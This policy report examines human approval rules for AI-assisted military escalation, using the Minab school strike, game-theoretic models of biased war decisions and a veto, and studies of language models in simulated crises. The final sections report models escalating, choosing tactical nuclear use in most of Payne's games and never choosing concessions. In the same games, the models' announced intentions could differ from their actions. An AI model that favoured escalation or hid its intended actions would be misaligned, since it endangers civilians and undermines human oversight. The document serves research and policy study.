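# Human ratification requirements for AI-driven escalation decisions

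## What is a human ratification requirement?

A human ratification requirement is a rule under which a decision to use force, or to use more of it, takes effect only if specified people consent. Constitutions have long given legislatures a vote on war, and armies have long reserved certain orders for senior officers. Such rules have become a subject in artificial intelligence (AI) policy because military software now proposes targets and courses of action faster than people can easily check them, and governments usually give the reassurance that a human still makes the final decision. The value of that reassurance depends a good deal on who that person is and what they know when asked to consent.

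### The strike on Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, cruise missiles hit a girls' elementary school in the southern Iranian city of Minab. A United Nations fact-finding mission attributed the strike to the United States and counted 157 dead, 123 of them children. The building had once been part of the Revolutionary Guard naval base next door, and US military records still listed it that way. US Central Command, which runs American operations in the region, plans strikes with the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines intelligence from many sources and lists proposed targets. Bloomberg's investigation, which EconoTimes relayed in *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), found that the school's site was among the targets Maven recommended for that day.

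Under US doctrine, a commander must approve any strike that Maven recommends. This approval comes in the fourth phase of a six-phase targeting cycle, which Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* (2026) sets out in a legal analysis of the case. First, the commander states objectives and gives guidance. Officers then develop and rank targets, and work out which weapons suit them. In the fourth phase, the commander decides and assigns forces. Units then plan and carry out the mission, and analysts assess the result. At each level of command, a military lawyer also confirms that the proposed targets are lawful. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, stated the rule publicly during the war: "Humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot" (quoted in Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare*, 2026).

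Bloomberg's account does not suggest that the software ordered the attack, so a person apparently approved it, and the missiles still hit the school. Maven's role is still disputed, and the Pentagon had not published its inquiry by late November. In March, officials thought AI was unlikely to be the cause, but Bloomberg's later sources said some Central Command staff had trusted Maven's recommendations too much. The case is relevant either way, because a human check is supposed to catch a bad target whether the error came from software or a person.

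### Terms

An escalation decision is a choice to start using force, to use more force or new weapons, or to attack new targets. This includes both adding one building to a strike list and starting a war. The decision is AI-driven if an AI system makes it, recommends it, or shapes it so strongly that people rarely depart from what the system proposes. The ratifier is the person or body whose consent the rule requires.

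Military writers usually describe the human role as either "in the loop", where a person must approve each action, or "on the loop", where the system acts and a person can stop it. The US Defense Department's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* uses similar categories, based mainly on the operator's role in selecting and engaging targets, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). But the directive does not require a person to approve every shot. It calls for designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and it exempts systems that are not weapon systems. Software that only proposes targets seems to be exempt. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, points out that treating the whole chain from detection to strike as a weapon would require a new definition. A presidential memorandum of June 2026 ordered an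 update of the directive within 90 days.

Wei and Shu (2026), in *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI*, call "human in the loop" too thin a phrase, because a person can be in the chain and have no real authority. They want people to be able to reject an output without wrecking the workflow, and to see which model and data produced it. They also want unclear or grave cases to go to a higher level, and no output to trigger force by itself. Their paper is conceptual, and they test none of these proposals. Still, their complaint is fair, and it is a reason to sort requirements by more than whether a human is present.

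### Four features of a requirement

Human ratification requirements differ most obviously in who must consent. The ratifier may be the operator at a console, a commander, a head of government, a legislature or the voting public. Ratifiers later in this list generally know less about the particular target but have more standing to judge whether the fighting is worth it.

Consent can come before the action, during it, or afterwards by a deadline. It can also come long before, as prior authorisation of a defined class of actions, usually with limits and an expiry date. Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) favour something close to this in *Meaningful Human Command*. A commander states the purpose and bounds of a mission, and the machine acts within them, much as a trusted subordinate would. They argue that directly controlling each action gives up the speed that armies want from the machines,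 and fails when an enemy jams the radio link. The drawback of prior authorisation is that the ratifier has to judge a situation that does not exist yet.

Minab may be a small-scale example of that cost. According to Just Security, three missiles struck the compound. After the first, the principal moved pupils into a prayer room and called their parents, and the second missile hit that room. It is still unknown whether anyone looked again between the first missile and the others. If one approval covered all three, the rule gave nobody an occasion to reconsider after the first.

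A ratification requirement also includes a default rule, which determines whether the action waits or goes ahead if the ratifier does not answer in time. In ordinary targeting, there is no strike without an answer. When a human is "on the loop", the system proceeds unless the human intervenes, so the difference between "in the loop" and "on the loop" is largely a difference in defaults. Legislative approval rules also have defaults. Germany's parliament, the Bundestag, must approve armed deployments abroad, but for small missions the law treats consent as given unless a parliamentary group or five per cent of members asks for a debate within seven days. The US War Powers Resolution of 1973 has the opposite default, at least on paper, since the president must end the fighting after about 60 days if Congress has not approved it. In a legislature, the default determines which side has to assemble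 a majority, so inattention favours the other side.

The Minab review seems to have broken down over what information the ratifier could see, though reports differ on how. The Los Angeles Times, as summarised in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, reported that an analyst had noticed changes at the site years earlier, but that the military missed the note in a set of computer systems that did not share data. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* adds that reviewers with outdated information would have had little reason to doubt the target. By contrast, The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) cites CNN's sources as saying that the targeting platform did carry warnings to re-verify old intelligence, and that officials ignored them for the sake of "expediency".

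Both versions could be true, but they need different fixes. Connecting the databases would put the analyst's note on the reviewer's screen, but it would not help if the reviewer skips warnings that are already there. Adding ratifiers would not help much either if they all read the same record. According to Just Security, a legal review based on the outdated classification would not have found the error.

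The person ratifying a decision needs time as well as information, because information that nobody has time to read is of no use. Hepworth and colleagues report that existing definitions of "meaningful human control", a term from the debate over autonomous weapons, tend to require that a trained operator have clear information and enough time to understand it and intervene. The same definitions also ask for predictable systems and a framework of accountability. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* (2026) reports that US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in Iran in the first 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds. This average does not show how long anyone spent on a given file, since many officers worked at once and had presumably prepared many of the targets in advance, but it does make it easier to understand why someone might be tempted to skip a warning.

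The table applies the four features to one example for each kind of ratifier. The example for the public is a failed 1930s proposal by Louis Ludlow, a congressman from Indiana, for a constitutional amendment that would have put declarations of war to a national referendum. In January 1938 the House of Representatives voted 209 to 188 against considering it. The example for a head of government is sole authority, which lets one leader order nuclear use without anyone else's consent. It restrains the armed forces, who may not launch without the order, but places no similar restraint on the leader.

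| Who consents | Example | When | If no answer comes | What the ratifier sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Crew of a Patriot air-defence battery in automatic mode | During the engagement | The battery fires | Radar tracks that the system has already labelled |
| Commander | US joint targeting cycle | Before the strike | No strike | A target file drawn from intelligence databases |
| Head of government | US president's sole authority over nuclear weapons | Before launch | No launch | A short briefing on the situation and the options |
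| Legislature | Bundestag vote on armed deployments abroad | Before, or afterwards in an emergency | No deployment, except for small missions | A motion stating the task, area, troop ceiling, duration and cost |
| Public | Ludlow's proposed referendum | Before a declaration of war, except after an attack | No declaration | Whatever the public debate brings out |

### Two purposes

People who ask for human consent may want either of two things from it, and arguments about AI in war often run them together.

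One purpose of a human ratification requirement is to catch machine errors, such as a false alarm, a misread image or a record ten years out of date. Any competent person with the right information and enough time could do this, and it does not much matter whether that person would suffer from a resulting war.

The other purpose is to make whoever takes the decision accountable to the people who would lose their lives or homes, or pay taxes, because of it. A competent ratifier can serve this purpose only by sharing those burdens, or by representing people who bear them and depending on those people in some way, for example for re-election.

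The Iran war shows how a rule can serve the first purpose but fail the second. *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (The Yeshiva World, 2026), citing a Bloomberg report, says that Central Command and Palantir made dozens of changes to Maven after Minab. The software now flags inconsistencies in the underlying intelligence and helps analysts judge whether a building is in civilian use, and officers review planned targets more strictly before anyone authorises a strike. If all of this had been in place in February and had worked perfectly, the school would have come off the target list and more than a hundred children would have lived, but the other targets would have stayed on the list and the war would still have gone ahead. President Donald Trump had already given the order to begin, and the targeting cycle starts from the commander's objectives. No reviewer in that cycle is responsible for asking whether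 the war is worth the burden on the Americans who fund and fight it, let alone on the Iranians who live under it.

American voters had a say of a kind in the midterm elections of 3 November, eight months after the war began in February. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that both Trump and Vice President JD Vance have acknowledged that the war probably contributed to their party's losses. A leader who expects such losses may hesitate to go to war, so elections have some bearing on the second purpose. But these elections came too late for voters to withhold consent from the war.

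Most official language about human control concerns only the first purpose. A draft defence bill that the Senate Armed Services Committee finished in June 2026 would require that commanders and operators be able to exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force" (quoted in Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*). This wording is stronger than the directive's, but everyone it names is inside the chain of command. The 2024 statement by the American and Chinese presidents on human control over the use of nuclear weapons also does not specify whom the human should answer to.

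The opposite failure is also possible. A parliament could debate a war for weeks and vote for it with every family's losses in mind, but still let unchecked software choose the targets.

The separation is not complete. Someone who will bear the consequences of a mistake has more reason to look for one, so a stake in the outcome might also improve error-checking. It is also unclear who counts as bearing the consequences. The families of Minab suffered more than any American did, but no ratification rule in the table gives a foreign population a vote.

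### Kant's argument and Fearon's puzzle

Immanuel Kant gave the classic statement of the second purpose in his 1795 essay "Perpetual Peace", where he argued that every state should have a republican constitution, meaning representative government with separate legislative and executive powers. Kant reasoned that if war requires the citizens' consent, they will hesitate, because they would have to do the fighting, pay for it out of their own property, repair the devastation and carry the debt into the peace. A ruler who owns the state, by contrast, gives up none of his banquets, hunts or palaces by going to war, so he can decide on it for trivial reasons and leave the diplomats to find a justification.

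Kant's argument predicts only that citizens will hesitate before going to war, and they may still agree to it. It also works only if the people who hold the veto are the people who would suffer in the war. That was not quite true even of Kant's own republic, because he denied the vote to women and servants, who would have suffered too. An officer who approves targets from a distant headquarters has a veto of sorts but very little to lose. Software has nothing to lose, so an AI-driven decision is even further from the citizens' decision Kant described than one made by his pleasure-seeking king.

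Kant's argument is about who gets to choose war, but a prior puzzle is why anyone chooses it. The political scientist James Fearon gave the puzzle its standard form in a 1995 article, "Rationalist Explanations for War". War destroys value, so there should be some settlement that both sides prefer to fighting. Suppose that two states dispute territory worth 100, that the first would win a war with probability 0.6, and that fighting would cost each side 10. War is then worth 50 to the first state (60 minus 10) and 30 to the second (40 minus 10). Both do better than war if the first state gets between 50 and 70, provided that neither side likes gambling for its own sake. If they fight anyway, something must have blocked the bargain. Lake and Wan (2025), in *Paradigm Shift*, list the three obstacles recognised in this literature: private information that each side has reason to misrepresent,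 promises that a side could not be trusted to keep once the balance of power had shifted, and stakes that cannot be divided. This account treats each state as a single actor with a single set of costs. Lake and Wan also note that the people who decide often face incentives quite different from the state's, a gap that Matthew Jackson and Massimo Morelli have modelled as "political bias".

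## Why does a decision-maker who bears little of war's cost fight more, and what does a veto change?

*Political Bias and War* (Jackson and Morelli, 2007) models a dispute without the usual obstacles to a settlement: both sides know the odds, the stakes can be divided and, in the simplest version, promises are binding. War can still break out, because the decision-maker may have a larger share in its rewards than in its losses.

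### The condition for war

Two countries, i and j, have wealth w_i and w_j. A war costs each of them a fraction C of its own wealth, win or lose. The winner then takes a fraction G of the loser's wealth. Country j wins with probability p_ji, which may depend on their wealth, and there are no draws.

Each country has one pivotal decision-maker, who could be a monarch, a president, the middle member of a ruling clique or the median voter. In country j this person holds a share a_j of the national wealth and would receive a share a'_j of any spoils. Suppose for now that nobody can pay for peace. If j attacks, its decision-maker loses C a_j w_j for certain and a further G a_j w_j in the event of defeat. Victory brings in G a'_j w_i. The expected gain is therefore p_ji G a'_j w_i, and the expected loss is [C + (1 − p_ji) G] a_j w_j. Dividing both by a_j leaves the ratio a'_j / a_j, which Jackson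 and Morelli call political bias and write as B_j. The decision-maker wants war if

B_j p_ji G w_i > [C + (1 − p_ji) G] w_j

When B_j is 1, this calculation is the same as the one for the country as a whole. When B_j is 3, each unit of expected spoils counts three times. Only the ratio of C to G matters, so doubling the prize has the same effect as halving the cost.

A leader's bias toward war depends on his share of the gains relative to his share of the costs, not on the absolute size of his stake. A king who owns half the country and would keep half the spoils is unbiased, while an official who owns almost nothing may be badly biased if a victory would greatly advance his career. So a leader who bears little of the cost is biased toward war only if he also stands to gain more than his share of the cost.

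Wealth here stands for anything a leader might care about. Jackson and Morelli mention personal glory, a general's wish to keep his troops busy, business for friends' companies, and the electoral advantage of being at war on polling day. The last of these is a source of bias in democracies too. Bias can also fall below 1, for example if a politician expects to lose office after a defeat and so gives the losses extra weight.

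### Unbiased peace

If both decision-makers have a bias of 1, at most one of them wants to fight, because one side expects to lose whatever spoils the other expects to win, and both bear the costs of war. The side that would lose can then offer the other a transfer in exchange for peace. Jackson and Morelli's "unbiased peace" result (their Proposition 3) shows that if countries can make transfers and the recipient can commit to peace afterwards, such an offer always exists and two unbiased countries never go to war.

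One of their numerical examples shows why both provisos matter. A country with wealth 1 faces a neighbour with wealth 10. C is 0.1, G is 0.2, and each side has an even chance of winning whatever its wealth. The poor country expects to win 1 and lose 0.2, so an attack is worth 0.8 to it. The rich country expects to lose 1.9 if attacked. Both are therefore better off if the rich country pays the poor one between 0.8 and 1.9 not to attack, provided the poor country keeps its word. If nothing holds it to its word, even a payment of 1.9 does not prevent an attack. After that payment the poor country has 2.9 and its neighbour 8.1, and an attack still offers the poor country an expected gain of 0.81 against an expected loss of 0.58. Jackson and Morelli give the Munich Agreement of 1938 as a historical example of a concession that failed for lack of commitment.

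They offer the result as a new explanation of the "democratic peace", the observation that democracies rarely fight one another. The explanation holds only to the extent that democratic leaders are less biased than dictators. The proof does not rely on elections, and two democracies with sufficiently biased leaders could fight.

### A leader with a bias of 3

Suppose both countries have wealth of 100 and an even chance of winning, with C at 0.1 and G at 0.4, as in another of Jackson and Morelli's examples. Country j expects to win 20, which is half of 40, and to lose 30, which is a certain 10 plus half of 40. Its net expected loss is 10, or a tenth of its wealth, and the average citizen expects to lose the same share. Its leader wants war if 20B is more than 30, so the threshold for the bias B is 1.5. For any two countries with equal wealth and even odds, the threshold is 1 + 2C/G.

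Now suppose the leader owns 1 per cent of the country and would collect 3 per cent of the spoils, which gives him a bias of 3. He expects to gain 0.6 and lose 0.3, so he attacks unless somebody pays him not to. Everyone else expects to gain 19.4 and lose 29.7, a net loss of 10.3.

An unbiased neighbour would pay up to 10 to avoid the war, and a leader with a bias of 3 would accept no less than 10. If the leader's bias is above 3, no payment satisfies both sides, and war follows even if every promise is enforceable.

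His own citizens could buy him off far more cheaply. They stand to lose 10.3, and he would settle for slightly more than 0.3. Davis (2021), in *War as a Redistributive Problem*, makes this a general objection. In his model, a government favours a group that profits from war, but it can also tax one group to compensate another. If compensation costs nothing, the government chooses peace even when it weights the favoured group 100 times as heavily as everyone else, because peace leaves more to share out. War becomes possible only if compensation has drawbacks, such as the expense of collecting taxes or the embarrassment of taxing soldiers to compensate arms contractors. Jackson and Morelli similarly concede that free transfers and full commitment among everyone involved would prevent war.

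The objection is sound in theory, but the frictions it requires are easy to find. Legislatures do not pay presidents not to invade other countries, and it is hard to say how much money would make up for the prestige of winning a war. A veto is a cruder remedy than a payment, but it does not require anyone to work out that amount.

### Adding a ratifier

Jackson and Morelli give each country a single decision-maker. This report extends their model by giving a second person a veto. The leader and the ratifier can have different biases, and if the ratifier doesn't answer, the country doesn't attack. Country j then starts a war only if both biases exceed the threshold, so it acts as if its only decision-maker were the less biased of the two.

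If the leader has a bias of 3, a ratifier with a bias of 1 compares an expected gain of 20 with an expected loss of 30 and refuses. A ratifier with a bias of 1.6 compares 32 with 30 and approves, although the country's expected net loss is still 10. Adding a ratifier helps prevent this kind of failure only if that person is less biased than everyone already in the chain. Ten officers with a bias of 1.6 therefore protect against it no better than one, though they might catch more errors.

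Jackson and Morelli already include a veto in their treatment of alliances, where they assume that an alliance attacks only if every member's leader agrees. They show that a world of many small countries can settle into two stable blocs if each bloc contains one of the two least biased countries, because that country's reluctance is enough to hold back the rest of its bloc.

An unbiased ratifier would still approve some wars. The poor country in the earlier example gains from attacking its rich neighbour, so a perfectly representative parliament would allow the attack. The veto aligns the decision with the ratifier's interests, and the country benefits to the extent that those interests match its own.

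The leader may also try to buy the ratifier's approval. Suppose she owns 1 per cent of the country and would receive 1 per cent of the spoils. War would cost her 0.1 on balance. The leader expects to gain 0.3, so he can promise her slightly more than 0.1 and still profit. He cannot compensate the whole public this way, because its expected loss is more than thirty times his expected gain. This is a reason to prefer a ratifier who answers to many people over one who merely has average interests, since the leader can buy off the second cheaply if nobody can punish her afterwards.

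### When war gets cheaper

Cheaper remote weapons might cut C, say from 0.1 to 0.02. The threshold then falls from 1.5 to 1.1, and a ratifier at 1.2 who would have refused now approves. A ratifier at exactly 1 still refuses, because with equal wealth and even odds the threshold stays above 1 whenever C is positive.

Better weapons would presumably also raise the attacker's chance of winning, which matters just as much. The table varies the cost and that chance, keeping both countries' wealth at 100 and G at 0.4.

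| Cost C | Chance of winning | Threshold | Attacking country expects | Ratifier at 1 | Ratifier at 1.2 | Ratifier at 1.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 50% | 1.5 | to lose 10 | refuses | refuses | approves |
| 0.02 | 50% | 1.1 | to lose 2 | refuses | approves | approves |
| 0.1 | 60% | 1.08 | to lose 2 | refuses | approves | approves |
| 0.02 | 60% | 0.75 | to gain 6 | approves | approves | approves |

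With both changes together, the veto stops nothing. The ratifier at 1 still weighs the home population's costs correctly, but those costs have become small. A requirement that works by making decision-makers feel the cost of war has less effect when that cost falls.

It is disputed whether weapons of this kind lower C. *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* (2024) argues that they reduce the human toll of starting and escalating a conflict, and that replacing soldiers makes aggression easier to accept at home. It also warns that the harm from extra conflicts could outweigh the lives saved in each one. In the example, five wars with C at 0.02 destroy as much at home as one war with C at 0.1.

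Lindsay (2024), in *The More Dismal Science*, doubts that war with AI will have low costs in practice, though he accepts that automation takes friendly forces out of danger and that, if it lowers costs on both sides, it narrows the range of settlements both would prefer to war. Machines that protect one's own troops also destroy the enemy's more efficiently, and the enemy may have them too. In Ukraine, both sides have used drones in a war of attrition. An opponent who cannot hurt soldiers may attack civilians instead, and Lindsay cites evidence that militants under drone attack carried out more terrorist attacks on civilians.

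If he is right, the danger is that the forecast of C falls while the war's actual cost does not. A ratifier consents based on a forecast, so an optimistic estimate of costs lowers the threshold just as a real reduction would.

### What is the bias of an AI system?

A machine owns no share of the national wealth and receives no spoils, so its bias, taken literally, is zero divided by zero. The definition can still be applied to a machine, because the inequality depends on how heavily the decision-maker weighs gains against losses, compared with the country. An AI system that counts all 20 of the expected gains but only half of the 30 in expected losses will recommend war exactly as a human with a bias of 2 would. In this example, leaving out more than a third of the losses is enough to make an attack appear worthwhile.

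A planning tool can leave out some of war's harms without anyone acting from malice or ambition. For example, a tool that scores targets destroyed against aircraft lost doesn't count war debt or reprisals against cities. The weight a system gives each harm depends on its objective, its training and its users' instructions, so the incentives of the people behind those choices matter. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026) gives some reason for concern, though it is not about war. It argues that the designers and buyers of decision systems tend to choose measures that are cheap or convenient for themselves and leave other people to bear the consequences of the resulting errors. It also argues that they put too much effort into preventing errors they expect to be blamed for. In a military system, that could make escalation more or less likely, depending on whether the buyer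 fears blame for a missed threat or for a needless strike.

One could try to measure the weights directly. Chupilkin (2025), in *The Prompt War*, asked GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model of the time, to play the leader of a nuclear-armed power and score its willingness to invade from 0 to 100. He varied seven facts across five scenarios and collected 64,000 answers. A chance of victory of at least 70 per cent, rather than at most 30, raised the score by about 23 points, and strong domestic support raised it by about 26. Heavy military casualties, a severe economic shock, many civilian deaths in the invaded country and universal condemnation each lowered it by 6 to 9 points.

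These figures do not support an estimated bias of about 3, because a jump in the odds from 30 to 70 per cent and a jump in deaths from 1,000 to 10,000 have no common unit, and there is no population's own weighting to compare them with. The weights were also unstable, as military casualties counted about twice as much when domestic support was high as when it was low. On one scenario, the average score ranged from 2 for GPT-4o to 39 for Claude Sonnet 3.5. Those models are long out of date, though the method would work as well on current ones. Jackson and Morelli's leader has the same bias, B, in every crisis, whereas a language model's B may differ with each version and prompt. Chupilkin's model also responded strongly to public opinion, although no public could vote it out, so it may have been imitating an accountable leader.

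A biased system can also lead a country into war even if it has no power to decide. *War as an Internal Information Problem* (Davis 2021), a very preliminary draft, models an unbiased leader who relies on an intelligence agency with a bias above 1. The agency knows whether the country's forces are strong, middling or weak, but the leader does not. The agency reports weakness honestly, because it does not want a war that the country is sure to lose. But it describes middling forces as strong, hoping that the leader will demand too much and the other side will fight. The leader understands the agency's motives but still cannot tell middling forces from strong ones. If the forces are likely enough to be strong, the leader's best choice is to risk a high demand, which sometimes leads to war.

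The same thing can happen to a ratifier. In the example with C at 0.1, a ratifier with a bias of 1 approves an attack if she believes the chance of winning is above 62.5 per cent. If the true chance is 50 per cent but the software reports 70, she consents to a war she would have refused had she known the true odds, even though she is perfectly representative. Davis's agency misleads on purpose, but an honest error of the same size would have the same effect. Such a ratifier needs a source for the odds that does not share the software's error, much as the reviewers of the Minab target needed something other than an outdated record.

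### What the veto leaves alone

In Jackson and Morelli's model, war follows if either country wants it, so a veto in country j does not restrain a leader in country i with a bias of 3. At most, it prevents j from starting a war that i would not have started. The veto may also leave j worse off, because a country whose threats need an unbiased person's consent loses the concessions that a biased leader could have extracted.

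The ratifier weighs only losses at home. The other country's wealth enters j's calculation only as a prize. In the last row of the table, the ratifier approves a war from which the attacker expects to gain 6 and its neighbour expects to lose 10. A veto held by people who bear their own country's costs protects foreigners only incidentally, when the attacker also expects to lose from the war.

Finally, the ratifier may be as biased as the leader. Glaeser (2006), in *The Political Economy of Warfare*, observes that wars are often popular with citizens who have little to gain from them materially and may lose much more. In his model, incumbents with an advantage in fighting wars may start them for domestic political reasons, against their country's interests. If voters can come to want a war that harms them, giving them or their representatives a veto does not guarantee a bias of 1.

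### Partial accountability can be worse than none

In *Domestic Political Survival and International Conflict*, Baliga, Lucca and Sjöström (2011) found a case where a state with a little accountability is less cautious than one with none, so not every step towards consent makes a state more cautious.

In an earlier version of the paper, from 2007, two leaders each choose to be aggressive or passive. Aggression has a cost, which differs from person to person. Being aggressive towards a passive opponent brings a gain, and being passive towards an aggressive one brings a larger loss. People with a very low cost of aggression are hawks, who always favour it, and people with a very high cost are doves, who never do. Those in between want to match the opponent's choice. Baliga and colleagues assume that the median voter is in this middle group and that hawks outnumber doves.

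After the leaders have acted, citizens decide whether to keep them. A dictator needs so little support that the doves alone can keep him in power. The leader of a limited democracy needs the support of a sizeable minority, and only the hawks are numerous enough to provide it on their own. The leader of a full democracy needs the support of the median voter.

| Outcome | Who supports the leader | Dictator | Limited democracy | Full democracy |
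|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both sides aggressive | Hawks and matchers | survives | survives | survives |
| Leader aggressive, opponent passive | Hawks | survives | survives | falls |
| Leader passive, opponent aggressive | Doves | survives | falls | falls |
| Both sides passive | Doves and matchers | survives | survives | survives |

The leader of a limited democracy can lose office for being too weak but never for being too aggressive, so attacking is always safe for his career. Leaders can lose office for either mistake in a full democracy and for neither in a dictatorship. In Jackson and Morelli's terms, the threat of removal pushes the bias of the limited democracy's leader above 1. The examples given of how the median voter judges leaders are Neville Chamberlain's fall after appeasing Hitler and Margaret Thatcher's re-election after the Falklands War.

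The effect of a ratification requirement can depend on who holds leaders to account and for what. A veto alone cannot create this bias, because it applies only when the leader proposes to attack and so cannot punish restraint. But the members of a ruling party or a security council who can block an attack can often dismiss the leader as well. If they forgive needless attacks and punish weakness, their influence may make him more aggressive, even if the formal rules require their consent.

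Baliga and colleagues tested the idea on militarised disputes between 1816 and 2000, which include wars and lesser acts such as firing a missile. They sorted countries into the three types with a standard index of democracy and compared pairs of countries. According to Kellogg Insight's *Is Democracy Good for Peace?* (2011), a summary from Baliga's business school, pairs of dictatorships were 36 per cent less likely to fight than pairs of limited democracies, and pairs of full democracies were 95 per cent less likely. According to the published abstract, limited democracies were more aggressive even outside periods of regime change, so the turmoil of such changes alone does not explain the result.

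The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. In the 2007 version, the baseline estimates imply that the odds of a dispute are about 44 per cent lower for pairs of dictatorships and 75 per cent lower for pairs of full democracies. Widening the middle category reduces the figure for dictatorships to about 30 per cent. The mechanism is plausible, but the data test it only indirectly, because they record which regimes fought and not whether their leaders feared removal by hawks, and because a middling score on the index can describe very different governments.

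By the same estimates, one country can do little alone. Baliga and colleagues estimate that when a dictatorship becomes a democracy, the probability of a dispute falls by 90 per cent if its opponent is a democracy, but by only 12 per cent if its opponent is a dictatorship. They also found that full democracies become aggressive faster than other regimes as their surroundings grow more hostile, which fits a median voter who wants to match the opponent.

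A newer study, *Reassessing the Democratic Peace* (Hegre, Bernhard and Teorell, 2018), used data on 173 countries from 1900 to 2010 to separate the effects of three democratic restraints on war: elections, checks by other state institutions such as legislatures and courts, and pressure from organised civil society. Elections had the weakest effect. A legislature's power to withhold consent before a war is one such institutional check, so the finding is mildly encouraging for ratification requirements. But the study measures constraints on the executive in general, and a country with a strong parliament usually has many other restraints besides a vote on war.

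## Do AI systems escalate more readily than people?

A ratifier changes the outcome only by refusing a machine's proposal. Suppose an AI system recommends an attack in 20 crises out of 100. If the ratifier would have attacked in 15 of those 20, her veto prevents five attacks, and if she would have attacked in all 20, it prevents none. Average rates alone don't show how many attacks a veto would prevent. A person and a machine might each favour attack in 15 crises but have none in common, and the veto would then block all 15 of the machine's recommendations. A veto also does nothing when the machine is more cautious than the person, since the person can usually attack without its recommendation.

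The evidence so far does not support a general answer. Most of it comes from simulated crises in which large language models, the technology behind chatbots, play national leaders or advise them. In the most direct comparison with human experts, the models were more aggressive in some respects and more cautious in others. In later simulations, the same model chose nuclear weapons almost never or every time, depending on the rules of the game and the wording of the prompt.

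### How a simulated crisis works

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) introduced a game that other researchers have since reused. One language model plays eight fictional nations, loosely modelled on real ones, each with a written history and goals. The game lasts 14 turns, each representing a day. For each nation on each turn, the model reads a description of the world and past events, writes up to 250 words of private reasoning, and picks up to three actions from a menu of 27, ranging from trade talks to a full nuclear attack. It can also send messages. All eight nations' choices take effect together, and a second model summarises the consequences for the next day's prompt.

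The researchers then give each nation a daily score by adding up points for its actions. A de-escalating action counts −2, a neutral one 0, posturing 4, non-violent escalation 12, violent escalation 28 and a nuclear strike 60. A nation that takes one de-escalating action, one act of posturing and one act of violent escalation in a day scores 30.

Rivera and colleagues tested five models from three starting points (no conflict, a recent invasion and a recent cyberattack), running ten games for each combination. Every model escalated at the start, and none de-escalated significantly over the 14 days. GPT-3.5's escalation score rose most steeply, from 10.15 to 26.02 in the games that began without a conflict. About 0.2 per cent of its actions in those games were nuclear strikes, or roughly one per game. GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 never used nuclear weapons. GPT-4-Base, which lacked the training that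 makes a model follow instructions and avoid harm, used them in about 7 per cent of its actions.

The score adds up a model's actions, so many small steps can outweigh a few grave ones. In the games without an initial conflict, GPT-4 averaged 9.78 and Llama-2-Chat 4.44, although only Llama-2-Chat used violence or nuclear weapons. GPT-4 took roughly three times as many actions as Llama-2-Chat.

Rivera and colleagues had no human players, but they note that people in comparable wargames usually act more cautiously than the models did. They suggest, but did not test, that the models may have learned from scholarly literature that concentrates on how states escalate.

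### A comparison with experts

Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024), in *Human vs. Machine*, gave people and models the same crisis. They recruited 214 people with military, government, intelligence or academic backgrounds and sorted them into 48 teams. Each team advised the US president on a confrontation near Taiwan between an American carrier group and many Chinese militia boats. First, the team recommended when to open fire and how to use a new AI-enabled weapon. In the scenario, the president then used the weapon regardless of the team's advice. It misfired and caused Chinese casualties, and the team had to plan a response. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o each played separately, 80 times per configuration, writing out an imaginary team's discussion and then its choices.

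GPT-3.5 and the experts did not differ significantly in how often they chose 16 of the 21 possible actions. The same was true of 10 actions for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o. All three models were more inclined than the experts to hold fire unless fired upon, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more willing to let the AI weapon target automatically.

The models look more aggressive than the human teams after a conciliatory first move. Of the human teams that began this way, 65 per cent turned aggressive in the second move, compared with 73 per cent for GPT-4, 85 per cent for GPT-3.5 and 86 per cent for GPT-4o. But there were so few human teams that the true human figure could plausibly be anywhere from 50 to 78 per cent. The study also used variants of a single crisis, so it cannot show whether experts and models would disagree about which crises justify force, the question that matters most for a veto.

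Lamparth and colleagues described the simulated players as strict pacifists in some runs and as aggressive sociopaths in others, and found no significant difference in what the teams chose. The players also rarely disagreed with one another. A model of that generation, standing in for the ratifier, could not have shown how a reluctant parliament would vote. All three models tested are now long out of date.

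### Nuclear crises between newer models

The most widely discussed recent result comes from *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), by Kenneth Payne of King's College London. Payne had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. Each pair of models met six times and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, each side assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from 30 options that ranged from complete surrender to an all-out nuclear attack on cities.

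Payne reports tactical nuclear use in 95 per cent of the games and threats of strategic nuclear attack in 76 per cent. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. In two of those cases, GPT-5.2 had chosen a lower level of escalation, but a rule that simulates accidents raised it to the maximum. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession.

The 95 per cent figure probably overstates deliberate nuclear use somewhat. Payne counts every action that scores 450 or more on his hidden scale, but two of those actions, at 850 and 950, are threats and preparations rather than strikes. The count also seems to include accidental escalation.

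A larger problem is that the game rewards escalation. The side that chooses the more forceful action gains territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and enough territory wins the game. Threats against cities have little effect on territory until one side has crossed the nuclear threshold. Some prompts also encourage escalation, including one that contains the warning "Failure to act preemptively means certain destruction." A human player who took those instructions at face value might well use nuclear weapons too. Payne had no human players, so it is unclear how much of the result is due to the models.

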